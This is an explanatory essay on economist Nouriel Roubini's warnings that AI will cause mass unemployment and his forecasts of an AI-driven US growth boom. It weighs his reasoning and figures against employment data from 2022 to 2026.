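# Nouriel Roubini on AI and automation as a global megathreat

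## Who is Nouriel Roubini, and what does he mean by a megathreat?

Nouriel Roubini is an American macroeconomist who studies growth, inflation, debt and unemployment across whole economies. He became famous for warning in 2006 of the housing crash that set off the 2008 financial crisis. In his book *Megathreats* (2022) he described ten connected dangers to the world's prosperity and peace. One of them was artificial intelligence (AI), which he expected to cause mass unemployment. Since 2025 he has also forecast that AI will bring the United States an economic boom.

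Born in Istanbul in 1958 to Iranian Jewish parents, Roubini grew up mostly in Milan and earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1988. His early research combined politics and economics. As Loungani (2009) recounts in *Seeing Crises Clearly*, a profile for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Roubini and two colleagues found that budget deficits tend to get out of control when many coalition partners share power, and more so when the coalition expects to be short-lived. He taught at Yale, moved to New York University in 1995, and spent about two years in the Clinton administration, at the Council of Economic Advisers and then the Treasury. He is now professor emeritus at NYU's Stern School of Business. According to the *Biography* on his website, he also runs a consultancy, Roubini Macro Associates, and is chief economist and portfolio manager at Atlas Capital Team and senior economic strategist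 to Hudson Bay Capital, the New York hedge fund that published his growth forecast of November 2025. He therefore advises investors on the same questions he writes about for the public.

### The 2006 warning

On 7 September 2006, Roubini told IMF economists that a crisis was coming. According to *Dr. Doom*, a New York Times Magazine profile (Mihm, 2008), he predicted that homeowners would default, trillions of dollars of mortgage-backed securities would unravel, and the global financial system would come to a halt. Loungani reports that he put the risk of a US recession in the following year at more than 50%. He also said that lenders who made "subprime" loans to risky borrowers would fail first, ABC News reported in *The Man Who Saw It Coming*. The press called him "Dr. Doom", though he says he would rather be "Dr. Realist".

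Some economists put Roubini's success down to persistence. Harvard Magazine's *Bearer of Bad News* (2008) quotes one critic as saying, "Even a stopped clock is right twice a day." Nariman Behravesh, then chief economist of the forecasting firm IHS Global Insight, complained in Entrepreneur's *The Prime of Mr. Nouriel Roubini* that Roubini had been gloomy for ten years and that "eventually something was going to be right."

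This criticism has some merit. For several years before late 2006, Roubini had mainly warned of a different crisis, a run on the dollar. In March 2009, after the crash, he expected the S&P 500 index of US shares to fall below 600 that year, but it finished the year above 1,115. Others had also seen trouble. Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, gave a speech in 2005 about excessive risk-taking in finance, and Roubini credits him for it. But Roubini correctly predicted how the crisis would spread, from mortgages to securities to the banks, which a forecaster who merely repeats "recession" every year would have no reason to get right. He made that prediction to an audience that could check it.

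### The ten threats

Roubini uses "megathreat" to mean a severe danger to prosperity or peace that builds slowly and makes other such dangers worse. The book has a chapter on each of the ten megathreats. The table sorts them into six groups, using the chapter titles in Forward Observer's *Megathreats Book Summary*.

| Group | Chapters | What Roubini fears |
|---|---|---|
| Debt and money | "The Mother of All Debt Crises"; "Private and Public Failures"; "The Easy Money Trap and the Boom-Bust Cycle"; "The Coming Great Stagflation"; "Currency Meltdowns and Financial Instability" | Mass defaults, bailouts that encourage more reckless borrowing, bubbles, weak growth with high inflation, a dollar in decline |
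| Demography | "The Demographic Time Bomb" | Too few workers to pay for the pensions and care of the old |
| Globalisation | "The End of Globalization?" | Trade barriers and a world economy split into blocs |
| AI | "The AI Threat" | Mass unemployment, with the gains going to the owners of the machines |
| US–China rivalry | "The New Cold War" | Economic separation and possibly war, with Taiwan as a flashpoint |
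| Climate | "An Uninhabitable Planet?" | Flooding, drought, mass migration and more frequent pandemics |

Half the list is about debt and money, the field where Roubini made his name. Pandemics have no chapter of their own. He treats them largely as a product of environmental damage, which brings wild animals and their diseases closer to people.

The AI chapter focuses on technological unemployment, which is joblessness that arises because machines replace labour faster than new work for people appears. Earlier waves of automation eventually produced new jobs, but Roubini doubts that this one will, and writes that "this revolution looks terminal." He also raises artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. In *The Age of Megathreats* (2022), a column for the opinion site Project Syndicate, he reported the view of some scientists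 that AGI could make humans obsolete, and called it "highly contentious". He also predicted in the column that language models such as GPT-3 would displace many jobs. He published it on 4 November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, when few macroeconomists were thinking about language models.

In *Megathreats*, Roubini added a claim about how the ten dangers combine. He did not discover any of them, as the reviewer for Publishers Weekly noted.

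### Why he treats them as one system

In a December 2022 podcast interview, McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on ‘megathreats,’ ‘polycrises,’ and ‘doom loops’ with Nouriel Roubini*, Roubini described the book as "a ten-by-ten matrix". Each threat affects the other nine, which makes ninety possible links. He complained that there were hundreds of books on climate change, and hundreds more on pandemics or geopolitics, but that their writers often failed to connect these subjects.

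One cycle in the November 2022 column involves AI. Rich countries are ageing, so they have fewer young workers. Immigrants used to fill the gap, but governments now restrict immigration, and they also want more goods made at home. Workers become scarce and expensive just as employers need them, so employers have a stronger reason to buy machines that do the work instead. Machines replace workers in routine jobs first, then in any office job that a firm can break into separate tasks. Tariffs do not help the people who lose those jobs, because tariffs keep out foreign goods but do not stop firms at home from automating. Roubini calls protectionism here an effort "to fight the last war". Inequality grows, and the people left behind vote for populists, who bring in more trade barriers and tighter limits on immigration, which start the cycle again.

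Each step is plausible, but the chain has a weak point because two of the ten threats can partly cancel out. Ageing creates a shortage of workers and automation creates a surplus. If a robot does a job that nobody was available to fill, no one becomes unemployed, and a country with many pensioners may benefit greatly. A matrix of connections should therefore include the links that help as well as the ones that hurt. Roubini partly concedes this. In the McKinsey interview, he counted eleven forces pushing towards lower growth and higher prices, and said that only technological innovation has historically pushed the other way.

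Other writers were describing a similar idea at the time. The historian Adam Tooze helped to popularise the word "polycrisis", which the Financial Times picked as one of its buzzwords of 2022. Roubini told his McKinsey interviewer that it was "the same idea", and in *Our Megathreatened Age* (2023) he treated the choice of term as a matter of taste. The terms differ slightly, since a megathreat is a single danger that may still lie ahead, while "polycrisis" refers to all the connected dangers together and suggests that the crisis has already begun.

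### The debt trap, and a forecast that failed

The threats that Roubini thought most urgent in 2022 were the financial ones, and they gave his theory an early test.

He began with potential growth, the rate at which an economy can grow without rising inflation. It is roughly the growth of the labour force plus the growth of productivity (output per hour worked). Ageing, trade barriers, climate damage, cyberattacks and the rest of his eleven forces lower potential growth or raise the cost of production. The result is stagflation, or weak growth with high inflation.

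Rich countries had been through stagflation in the 1970s, but they had little debt then. Roubini told McKinsey that the world's public and private debt came to less than one year's output in that decade, and to three and a half years' output by 2021. Interest rates near zero hid the burden for a long time by keeping even insolvent borrowers, which he calls "zombies", afloat. After the 2008 crash, prices were under downward pressure, so central banks could cut rates and governments could rescue whoever they liked. High inflation ruled this out. Raising rates would bankrupt the zombies and cause a recession, while holding back would let inflation continue.

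Roubini therefore predicted that central banks would back down from fighting inflation, and that the recession would be "long and severe" rather than "short and shallow". He noted that over the previous 60 years, whenever US inflation was above 5% and unemployment below 5%, the Federal Reserve's attempts to bring inflation down to its target had caused a recession. In December 2022, he thought a severe recession was likely within the next year.

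In November 2023, Roubini acknowledged that the United States had avoided the recession he had forecast, that inflation had fallen around the world, and that central banks had "not blinked" so far. He added that the United States might still have a "short and shallow" recession. His central forecast for the US economy was wrong, and the rule he had based it on had failed after holding for 60 years. His other forecasts did better. Inflation was still above target in the rich countries, the euro area and Britain were close to recession, and rising interest rates had caused heavy losses for bondholders.

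Roubini's record in 2006 and 2022 suggests that he is good at finding where an economy is under strain but much less good at predicting when, or whether, a crisis will follow. That matters for his AI forecasts, some of which run to 2050. His account of how AI could put people out of work deserves more weight than the dates and percentages he attaches to it.

### Two endings

Roubini closes the book with two possible futures, and gives most of the space to the dark one. *Dr Doom Strikes Again*, a review by Davies, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, summarizes it. In that future, inflation drives up interest rates, and economies fall into recession, then into what Roubini calls the "Great Stagflationary Debt Crisis". The dollar loses its dominance, partly because Washington has used it as a weapon through sanctions, and the United States faces a hostile alliance of China, Russia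 and Iran. Italy may go bankrupt and bring down the euro. Meanwhile AI leaves a small group of highly skilled people in work and most others without the skills to compete.

The hopeful ending depends on technology. Nuclear fusion might supply clean energy, AI might help protect people from pandemics, and automation might make finance less prone to boom and bust. Above all, technology might make economies grow much faster. *Megathreats by Nouriel Roubini*, a Financial Times review (Thornhill, 2022), reports that growth of more than 5% a year, if widely shared and sustainable, could curb many of the threats and pay for a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. That growth rate is more than twice what has been usual in the US this century. AI is thus one of the ten threats and also the main hope of escaping the other nine, an irony Roubini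 acknowledged when he wrote that "computers poised to displace us must come to our rescue."

In the November 2022 column, Roubini judged the dystopian ending "much more likely than a happier outcome." He later moved away from that judgement but kept the idea of paying people who no longer have work. Ma (2026) reports in *'Dr. Doom' Nouriel Roubini says we're headed for universal basic income* that in July 2026 he was still predicting UBI or "some form of socialism", and calling that the optimistic case.

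Most reviewers found Roubini's account of the threats stronger than his solutions. Thornhill called the warnings "disturbingly plausible", but he and Woodman, who edits the magazine Dialogue, both counted only seven pages on the hopeful future, which Roubini himself labels "wishful thinking". Thornhill also thought Roubini should have mentioned that humanity had come through terrible times before. The reviewer for the British site Reaction, in *Nouriel Roubini Megathreats is not a book for the fainthearted*, found 40 pages out of 273 on whether anyone could avert the disaster, but the most specific advice in them was for investors who wanted to protect their money. Davies found these last chapters "strangely bathetic". He also noted that Roubini got the first name of the governor of the Bank of England wrong, and disputed his claim that hostility to the euro was rising across Europe, since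 polls showed record support for the currency. Even so, he thought the main thesis deserved serious consideration, noting that Roubini had "been right before".

The complaint about balance carries more weight now than it did in 2022, because Roubini has since drawn attention to the book's hopeful pages. His website lists the book under the heading *Warned of "Megathreats" and a Secular Boom* ("secular" is economists' word for long-lasting). In an early 2026 television interview, available on Dailymotion, he said that the technologies needed for the "utopian" outcome were speculative when he wrote the book and had since become real. He did describe that outcome before ChatGPT's release, but he called it unlikely, and the book advised investors to hold more cash, which would have been poor preparation for a boom.

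## Why does he expect AI to destroy jobs when earlier machines did not?

Roubini was already worried about machines and jobs eight years before *Megathreats*, when he published the column *Where Will All the Workers Go?* (31 December 2014). In it he described three biases of new technology. It is capital-intensive, which favours people who already have money to invest; skill-intensive, which favours people who already have technical training; and labour-saving, which reduces the number of unskilled and semi-skilled jobs.

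He was thinking mainly of factories, and imagined one with a single worker tending 1,000 robots. But he also doubted that new service jobs would keep making up for lost factory jobs. In the full text, which the World Economic Forum republished as *What happens when automation leads to job losses?*, he gave the example of a New York patient whose MRI scan goes to a radiologist in Bangalore for a quarter of the New York price. He suggested that software might soon undercut that radiologist too. He thought driverless cars might make millions of jobs obsolete "in a matter of years".

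The column was much more cautious than *Megathreats*. Roubini wrote that it was "uncertain" whether demand for labour would keep growing without the right policies. He put education first among those policies, and took some comfort from the fact that earlier reformers had abolished child labour and built a safety net. By the time he wrote the book, he had come to think that education was "no panacea" and that far more kinds of work were at risk.

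### Why the old escape route may close

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper by DG Trésor, the French Treasury, describes two opposite effects of machines on employment. Machines replace workers whose tasks they can do, but they also make other workers more productive, which can lead firms to hire more people. Roubini accepts that in past industrial revolutions the hiring eventually outweighed the losses. In *The AI Threat* (2023), which the journal Horizons published as an edited excerpt from the book, he describes how factories hired the workers that farms no longer needed, and how services started hiring when factory jobs disappeared.

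Roubini thinks people found new work after earlier waves of automation because the machines replaced muscle, while the good new jobs required brains. He borrows a comparison from the economist Wassily Leontief, who wrote in 1982 that workers might be replaced as horses were. Horses had only their strength to offer, so no new work appeared for them when engines became stronger and cheaper. People could move into knowledge work, but Roubini thinks AI now threatens that too because "we have lost our monopoly on knowledge."

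Roubini expects machines to take creative jobs after they take routine jobs and step-by-step office work, such as processing payments or reading legal documents. His main example of machine creativity is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016, partly with a move that astonished expert players. He thinks jobs that depend on empathy are also at risk, since Japanese hospitals already use robots to help care for elderly patients.

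Roubini's argument depends mainly on where displaced workers go next. A power loom could do a weaver's job but not the factory or office job that the weaver's children moved into, whereas a general-purpose AI system might be able to do both. Roubini accepts that new occupations may appear, but says "tailored algorithms" may fill those as well. If he is right, creating new kinds of work would do little to keep people employed. Otherwise, AI could eliminate many existing jobs and still leave people employed, as the decline of farming did.

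Language models cannot lay pipes or clean hotel rooms, but Roubini expects robots to take over manual work too, and he has become more insistent about this since the book. In January 2025 he said on a podcast, according to Yahoo Finance's *Humanoid Robots May Upend Economy, Warns Nouriel "Dr. Doom" Roubini*, that humanoid robots would start following and replacing factory workers, builders, chefs and housekeepers "in the next literally year or two". That period ends in January 2027. As elsewhere, Roubini sets a very short deadline that his argument does not need.

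Two of Roubini's claims are also in tension. He still says, as he did in 2014, that technology favours the highly skilled, and he expects the top 5% by skill to grow richer. Yet he also says that AI will take over advanced cognitive and creative work, which is what most of those people do. Both claims can be true at different times. AI might first allow the best lawyer in a firm to do the work of ten, and later do that lawyer's work too. But Roubini does not say when the first stage will end, and he admits that nobody knows how long it will take for most workers to become irrelevant.

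### What the optimists say

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argued in *The Second Machine Age* (2014) that people are bad at imagining future jobs. People who watched farm work disappear could not have foreseen careers in electronics or data processing, and nobody today can list the jobs of 2050. Roubini calls this "a fair question" and answers with his distinction between muscle and brain. He adds that there will still be jobs for people, "but who will want them?"

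Roubini explains why history is no guarantee, but he does not show that new jobs will fail to appear. He would need to show that people will have no advantage left in cost, in skill or because customers prefer a person. Some of his own examples suggest otherwise. Walmart dropped its inventory robots in 2020 because people could scan the shelves more simply and efficiently. The restaurant chain CaliBurger retired the first version of Flippy, its burger-flipping robot, and hired more staff. Roubini treats such cases as delays, and CaliBurger did later install a second version. Still, a delay of ten or twenty years would give workers and schools much more time to adjust.

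David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives a different reply. With cash machines, banks needed fewer tellers to hand out money, but they opened more branches and moved would-be tellers to more productive work. Roubini mentions this example but never directly answers it. He instead cites Autor's finding that there is plenty of work for the highly skilled and the very low-skilled, while jobs in the middle are at risk because they follow "well-defined and codified procedures". Roubini argues that learning algorithms will spread from these middle-skilled jobs to the work of doctors, lawyers and teachers.

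Roubini could reply that the cash machine took over only one task, so the rest of the teller's job still needed a person. A system that can also give advice, sell a mortgage and handle a complaint would leave much less for the teller to move into. Whether AI affects jobs as the cash machine did therefore depends on how much of a job it can do, and on whether lower costs make customers want more of the service.

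Autor also says that the problem is the quality and accessibility of jobs, rather than their number. Much of what Roubini fears fits this description. He predicts a "precariat" of educated and semi-skilled people who lose their careers to AI and drift between gigs with unstable pay and no benefits. These people would still have work. Elsewhere he predicts that most people will have no work at all, and his later forecast of 80% unemployment reflects this second prediction. He moves between the two without distinguishing them, but his argument for a precariat does not give a reason to expect mass joblessness.

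### From lower wages to weaker spending

Roubini expects AI to hurt many of the people who keep their jobs. Employers have less reason to pay people well for work that a machine can do more cheaply, and displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs. The savings go to the machines' owners.

He then argues that this can damage the whole economy through underconsumption, a shortfall of spending caused by income moving from people who spend most of it to people who save much of it. For example, if AI moves $100 from a worker who would have spent $95 of it to a shareholder who spends $50, shops sell $45 less. They then need fewer staff, and spending falls again as some of those staff lose their incomes. Roubini illustrates the point with a conversation between Henry Ford and the union leader Walter Reuther, though he notes there is no evidence it took place. Ford asks how robots will pay union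 dues, and Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy his cars. Roubini calls the idea "neo-Marxian", but he had already made the same argument in plainer terms in 2014.

The argument is weak on what happens to the other $50. If the shareholder's savings pay for a new power station or data centre, builders and engineers earn that money, and total spending does not have to fall. Underconsumption becomes a lasting problem only if people want to save more than firms want to invest and neither lower interest rates nor government spending closes the gap. This happened after 2008, but it does not follow from inequality alone. Roubini does not discuss these conditions in his essay, although he does say that governments could keep demand up by taxing the winners and redistributing the money.

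Citing the economist Daniel Susskind, Roubini also reports that the share of US income going to the top 0.1% rose more than three and a half times between 1981 and 2017. This is good evidence that the gains from growth can go mostly to the top, but it isn't evidence that AI is the cause, since the rise happened before ChatGPT existed and while the economy was still adding jobs.

### The numbers he relies on

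The most famous statistic in the essay comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who studied 702 occupations in 2013 and estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk from computers. They asked machine-learning experts whether computers could do 70 of the occupations, then used a statistical model to score the rest by how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one needs. Their figure measures technical exposure. They said they were not estimating how many jobs firms would automate, which also depends on wages, the price of the machines, regulation and what customers will accept.

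Roubini reports the 47% fairly enough, as the share of jobs "highly vulnerable to substitution". But he adds "in the near future", where Frey and Osborne wrote of an unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two. In the next sentence he recalls that 25% of Americans were out of work in the Great Depression. The reader naturally compares the two numbers, though the 47% refers to jobs that a machine might be able to do and the 25% to people without work. Naked Capitalism's *Technology Displacing Jobs*, which carried an analysis applying similar risk scores to Europe, points out that jobs also change, because workers have time for other tasks when machines take over some of them.

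Roubini has stronger evidence from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who measured the effects industrial robots had already had. He says they found that one more robot per thousand workers reduces employment by 0.2% and wages by half a percent. In the paper they published in 2020, based on local labour markets across the United States, they estimated that it reduces the share of the population with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Roubini rounds the wage effect up and understates the job losses by confusing percentage points with percent. If 60% of people have jobs, a fall of 0.2 percentage points means that about 0.33% of jobs disappear.

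This study partly supports Roubini by showing that a machine can reduce both employment and wages even after firms and workers have had time to adjust. But he goes too far when he asks how society can progress if automation "reverses the trend" of rising jobs and incomes. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much lower employment was than it would have been without the robots. Total employment can still rise despite such a loss, and in the United States it did. The robots they studied were also welding and assembly machines, so the estimate does not necessarily apply to software that drafts contracts.

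Roubini's comparison of Meta and Ford is the least useful of the three. In late 2021, Meta had a market value of $942 billion and roughly 60,000 employees. Ford had a market value of $77 billion and 186,000 employees. Meta's market value per worker was $15.7 million, 38 times Ford's figure of about $414,000. Roubini concludes that there are "fewer places for human workers to go".

But market value reflects the profits investors expect, and has no fixed relationship with the number of people a company needs. If Meta's share price halved overnight, its value per worker would halve too, without anyone being hired or fired. More importantly, displaced factory workers found jobs in hospitals, schools, shops, restaurants and offices, not at technology companies. Comparing two companies doesn't show whether those other employers are hiring. The figures do illustrate his point about ownership, which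 is that a company can now become enormously valuable while paying wages to relatively few people.

### What has happened to jobs by 2026

Brynjolfsson, one of the optimists Roubini set out to answer, has since produced some of the clearest evidence of trouble. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP for a fixed group of US firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026.

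Total employment in these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people in the exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer jobs than if they had kept pace with their peers in the others (89 divided by 110 is 0.81). This gap was 15% a year earlier, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

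These results partly support Roubini on brain work. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help them work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also distinguish knowledge learned from textbooks and written procedures from knowledge gained through practice. Young workers are losing ground in occupations that depend on the textbook kind, and experienced workers are gaining in occupations that depend on practice. Machines can therefore do only some knowledge work so far, though Roubini would presumably reply that they will take over the work that depends on practice next.

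The data so far count against his claim that workers have nowhere left to go. Young people found more jobs in occupations less exposed to AI, which include most manual work. Those jobs made up for most but not quite all of the losses, so total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 2%.

The data also look different from the upheaval he describes, in which people lose careers they already have. Firms are hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but not dismissing more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers had become less likely to leave or lose a job, and that this drop was no smaller in the jobs most exposed to AI. This is one reason the US unemployment rate may be a poor early warning. A graduate who stays at university, or takes a job in a restaurant instead of a law firm, does not count as unemployed.

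It is still uncertain how much of this is due to AI. In their summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their figures are not causal estimates. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, call it premature to blame AI, because the jobs most exposed to it are often ones people can do from home, and remote work also spread after the pandemic. But remote work explains only a little of the gap in the ADP data. Before adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap is about 15 points.

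Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes a bigger difference, shrinking the gap to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Perhaps something else has gone wrong in the market for graduates. Or perhaps AI is particularly good at what graduates learn, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect being measured. Roubini leans towards the second explanation in his essay, since he predicts that education will pay less as AI displaces skilled work.

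*You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, supports this finding with US government records rather than one company's payrolls. In the most exposed combinations of industry and state, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12%, after statistical adjustment, in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, again mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

France shows a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study of October 2026, looked at permanent contracts in more than 1,500 occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations, which include translators and journalists, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer young hires a year in the exposed occupations.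 It does not mean 75,000 fewer jobs, because contract endings in this age group also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. *Generative AI* also reports no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

The Canadian evidence is more mixed. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Another study for the agency, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that by December 2025 employment had generally grown in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* notes that growth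 was weaker for people without a bachelor's degree, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is harming educated workers first.

Researchers at the Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI were having more trouble finding work. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025, with virtually no difference in how often people lost or left their jobs. The researchers cautioned that AI might not be the only cause. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is more sceptical. In *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026), it points out that young people's prospects in its member countries began to worsen before language models became widespread.

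None of these studies shows the fall in wages that Roubini expects. In the ADP data, firms have adjusted by hiring fewer people, and base pay has hardly changed, although it excludes bonuses and shares. The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, shows more directly whether income is moving to owners. In the United States it has been declining since about 2000. That fits Roubini's 2014 account of labour-saving technology, but economists also blame import competition, weaker unions and the market power of large companies, most of which long predate generative AI. If the labour share began to fall faster in the industries that use AI most, that would be stronger evidence for his view.

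## How can he forecast both a boom and 80% unemployment?

Roubini expects the boom to come first. In his scenario, US growth rises from about 2% a year to 4% by 2030, while most people still have jobs. Over the following two decades, machines take over nearly all work, and by about 2050 the economy is growing by 10% a year with 80% of people unemployed. The two forecasts are compatible because an economy can grow without workers if its machines produce enough. He gets the 4% from a sum that anyone can check, but he gives no calculation for the 80%.

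### How he gets to 4%

In April 2025, Roubini predicted 4% growth by 2030 and perhaps 6% by 2040. He said "Mickey Mouse could be in power" and it would still happen, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Roubini Sees More Market Drops Ahead* (2025). He set out the full argument that November in Hudson Bay Capital's *Tech Trumps Tariffs* (2025). He argues that technology could add about 2 percentage points to US potential growth, while tariffs, limits on immigration and other bad policies subtract only about 0.5. He expects the damage to stay small because financial markets, an independent Federal Reserve, sensible advisers and a thin Republican majority in Congress all restrain President Trump. For instance, after Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April 2025, shares and the dollar fell, and he retreated.

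Those figures raise growth from 2% to 3.5%, not 4%. Roubini reaches 4% with a different sum, which leaves out the growth lost to bad policy. He begins with labour supply growth of 0.8–0.9% a year, a figure from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic forecasts for Congress. He adds 1.4% for ordinary productivity growth. Estimates of AI's extra contribution, from institutions such as the OECD and Goldman Sachs, range from 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, and he takes the midpoint of 1.0. Finally, he adds 0.6–0.7 points for capital expenditure (capex) on data centres, which brings the total to 3.8–4.0%.

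He calls the capex boost temporary, so it matters how much growth remains without it.

| AI's yearly contribution | Growth with data-centre capex | Growth without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points (his low figure) | 3.3–3.5% | 2.7–2.8% |
| 1.0 point (his midpoint) | 3.8–4.0% | 3.2–3.3% |
| 1.5 points (his high figure) | 4.3–4.5% | 3.7–3.8% |

The right-hand column is the better guide to potential growth. Building a data centre adds to spending straight away, but it raises what the economy can produce only through the computing it later provides, which the estimates of AI's contribution may already include. Construction also adds to growth only while spending on it keeps rising, so its contribution falls to zero if spending levels off, even at a high level. Roubini's midpoint gives about 2.7–2.8% without capex and after subtracting the half point for bad policy.

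His starting point is generous too. He gets 2.2–2.3% growth from labour supply and ordinary productivity before counting AI, yet he cites the CBO's estimate of potential growth as 1.8%. The labour figure also depends on immigration, which he says Trump is restricting.

Even 2.7% growth would be well above the official forecasts. In another 2025 column, *America's Economic Tailwinds Will Override Trump and His Tariffs*, Roubini contrasted his 4% with the IMF's 1.8%. The CBO expects growth to average 1.6% between 2025 and 2055.

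Roubini argues that the acceleration has already begun. Productivity grew about 0.8% a year in 2010–2018, but 1.9% a year after 2019 and 2.3% in 2024. The economy also grew about 2.8% a year in 2023–2024 while inflation fell, which he takes as a sign that potential growth was closer to 3% than 2%. This is reasonable evidence, though inflation also fell because supply chains were recovering from the pandemic.

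With labour supply growing by 0.8–0.9% a year, 4% economic growth would still require productivity to rise by more than 3% a year, nearly a percentage point faster than in 2024.

His short-term forecasts for 2025 were too gloomy. In the column on tailwinds he predicted inflation above 4% that year and perhaps a shallow recession. By November he expected core inflation, which excludes food and energy, of about 3.2%, and a "growth recession", in which growth is positive but below potential. In a television interview early in 2026 he noted that output had grown at a rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2025, and that the growth recession "everybody" had predicted had not arrived.

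### Could there be a boom and a bubble?

Roubini's growth forecast also explains why he denies that AI shares are in a bubble, that is, priced far above what future profits can justify. High prices make sense if profits are about to grow quickly. In *Insight Tech Trumps Tariffs* (2025), his Financial Times version of the argument, Roubini adds that US shares returned around 10% a year during two decades of 2% growth, so they should return more when growth is faster.

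That does not follow, because an investor's return depends on the price paid at the start and on who receives the gains. The economist Stephen Kirchner, in *Did Nouriel Roubini curse US exceptionalism?* (2026), points out that competition may pass AI's benefits to consumers through lower prices. Kirchner calls this the good outcome, but it would disappoint shareholders.

Roubini cites an estimate by Jason Cuttler, a colleague at Hudson Bay, that the S&P 500 was worth about 9,000 if investors had reason for optimism and about 5,200 in a period of chaos. The index stood between roughly 6,500 and 6,900 that month, so shares were underpriced if Roubini was right about growth and overpriced if he was badly wrong.

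Kirchner also doubts that market reactions will restrain Trump. Investors have come to expect him to back down, so they react less to his threats, which gives him less reason to back down. If Kirchner is right, bad policy could reduce growth by more than the half a percentage point that Roubini estimates without explaining how he derived it. Kirchner adds that investors were already generally optimistic about America, and that Marcus Nunes, another critic, had thoroughly criticized the forecasting method in the short version of Roubini's argument.

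Raghuram Rajan, whom Roubini credits with an early warning before the 2008 crisis, has made the most serious case for caution, though he was not replying to Roubini. In *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania*, Rajan (2026) observes that AI companies are borrowing heavily and must repay their lenders whether or not profits arrive on time. Better chips could quickly make existing data centres obsolete. No company has held a lasting lead in AI models, so competition may hold profits down. Most large businesses have also yet to rebuild their operations around AI. Rajan still expects AI to pay off eventually, but not for every company.

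Roubini also expects some companies to fail, but he thinks credit losses will mostly stay isolated. In 2006 he traced how losses would spread from mortgages to securities to banks. *Tech Trumps Tariffs* contains no similar analysis of who has lent to AI companies and what would happen if those companies could not repay.

Roubini has not changed his mind on the bubble. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg that the world was in a real investment boom, according to Bu (2026), *“末日博士”鲁比尼*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He said share prices could fall temporarily, and listed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, an escalation of the war in Iran and rising bond yields as further risks. In mid-November his website featured an article headed "Roubini Remains Bullish on AI Despite Market Turbulence".

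### From the boom to 80% unemployment

In the early 2026 interview, Roubini said employment would follow an "inverted" J-curve. A J-curve describes something that gets worse before it gets better, and he expects employment to do the opposite. In his forecast, firms need more workers at first because they are building data centres and investing across the economy. For a few years most workers are fine, although graduates struggle to find a first job. Later, AGI arrives and unemployment becomes permanent.

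The first stage is plausible but hard to test. In *Tech Trumps Tariffs*, Roubini attributed some of the recent weakness in the job market to firms using AI instead of people. AI could well create jobs in construction while removing them in offices. But he does not say how large either effect should be, so both strong and weak employment figures before 2030 would fit his account.

His dates for AGI also vary. *Tech Trumps Tariffs* calls it "plausible by 2030", and *Reaffirms American Exceptionalism Will Continue* (2025), on his website, gives "2030 or earlier". In the interview he said that "by 2046, by 2050, we have AGI". Perhaps he meant that AGI would take until then to spread through the economy. If so, he needs to explain a delay of up to 20 years, because the speed of adoption would determine how long workers have to adjust.

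The growth and unemployment figures together imply a very large rise in productivity. If growth climbs steadily from 4% in 2030 to 6% in 2040 and 10% in 2050, while the share of the labour force in work falls from 96% to 20%, output would reach about three and a half times its 2030 level with roughly a fifth of the workers. Output per worker would have to increase about seventeenfold over those 20 years, or 15% a year. That is conceivable if machines can do almost everything, including building more machines, but it is more than six times the rate of productivity growth in 2024.

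Roubini said output would double every five years at 10% growth. Doubling at that rate takes about 7.3 years, and doubling in five years requires growth of nearly 15%.

It is also unclear what he means by 80% unemployment. The official rate, which was 4.1% in October 2026, counts only people who are looking for work. If most people lived on UBI and stopped looking, the official rate could be very low. He presumably means that 80% of people would have no job. About 40% of American adults have none today, because they are retired, studying, caring for someone or out of work for other reasons. That share would double, which is an enormous change but a smaller one than a rise from 4% to 80%.

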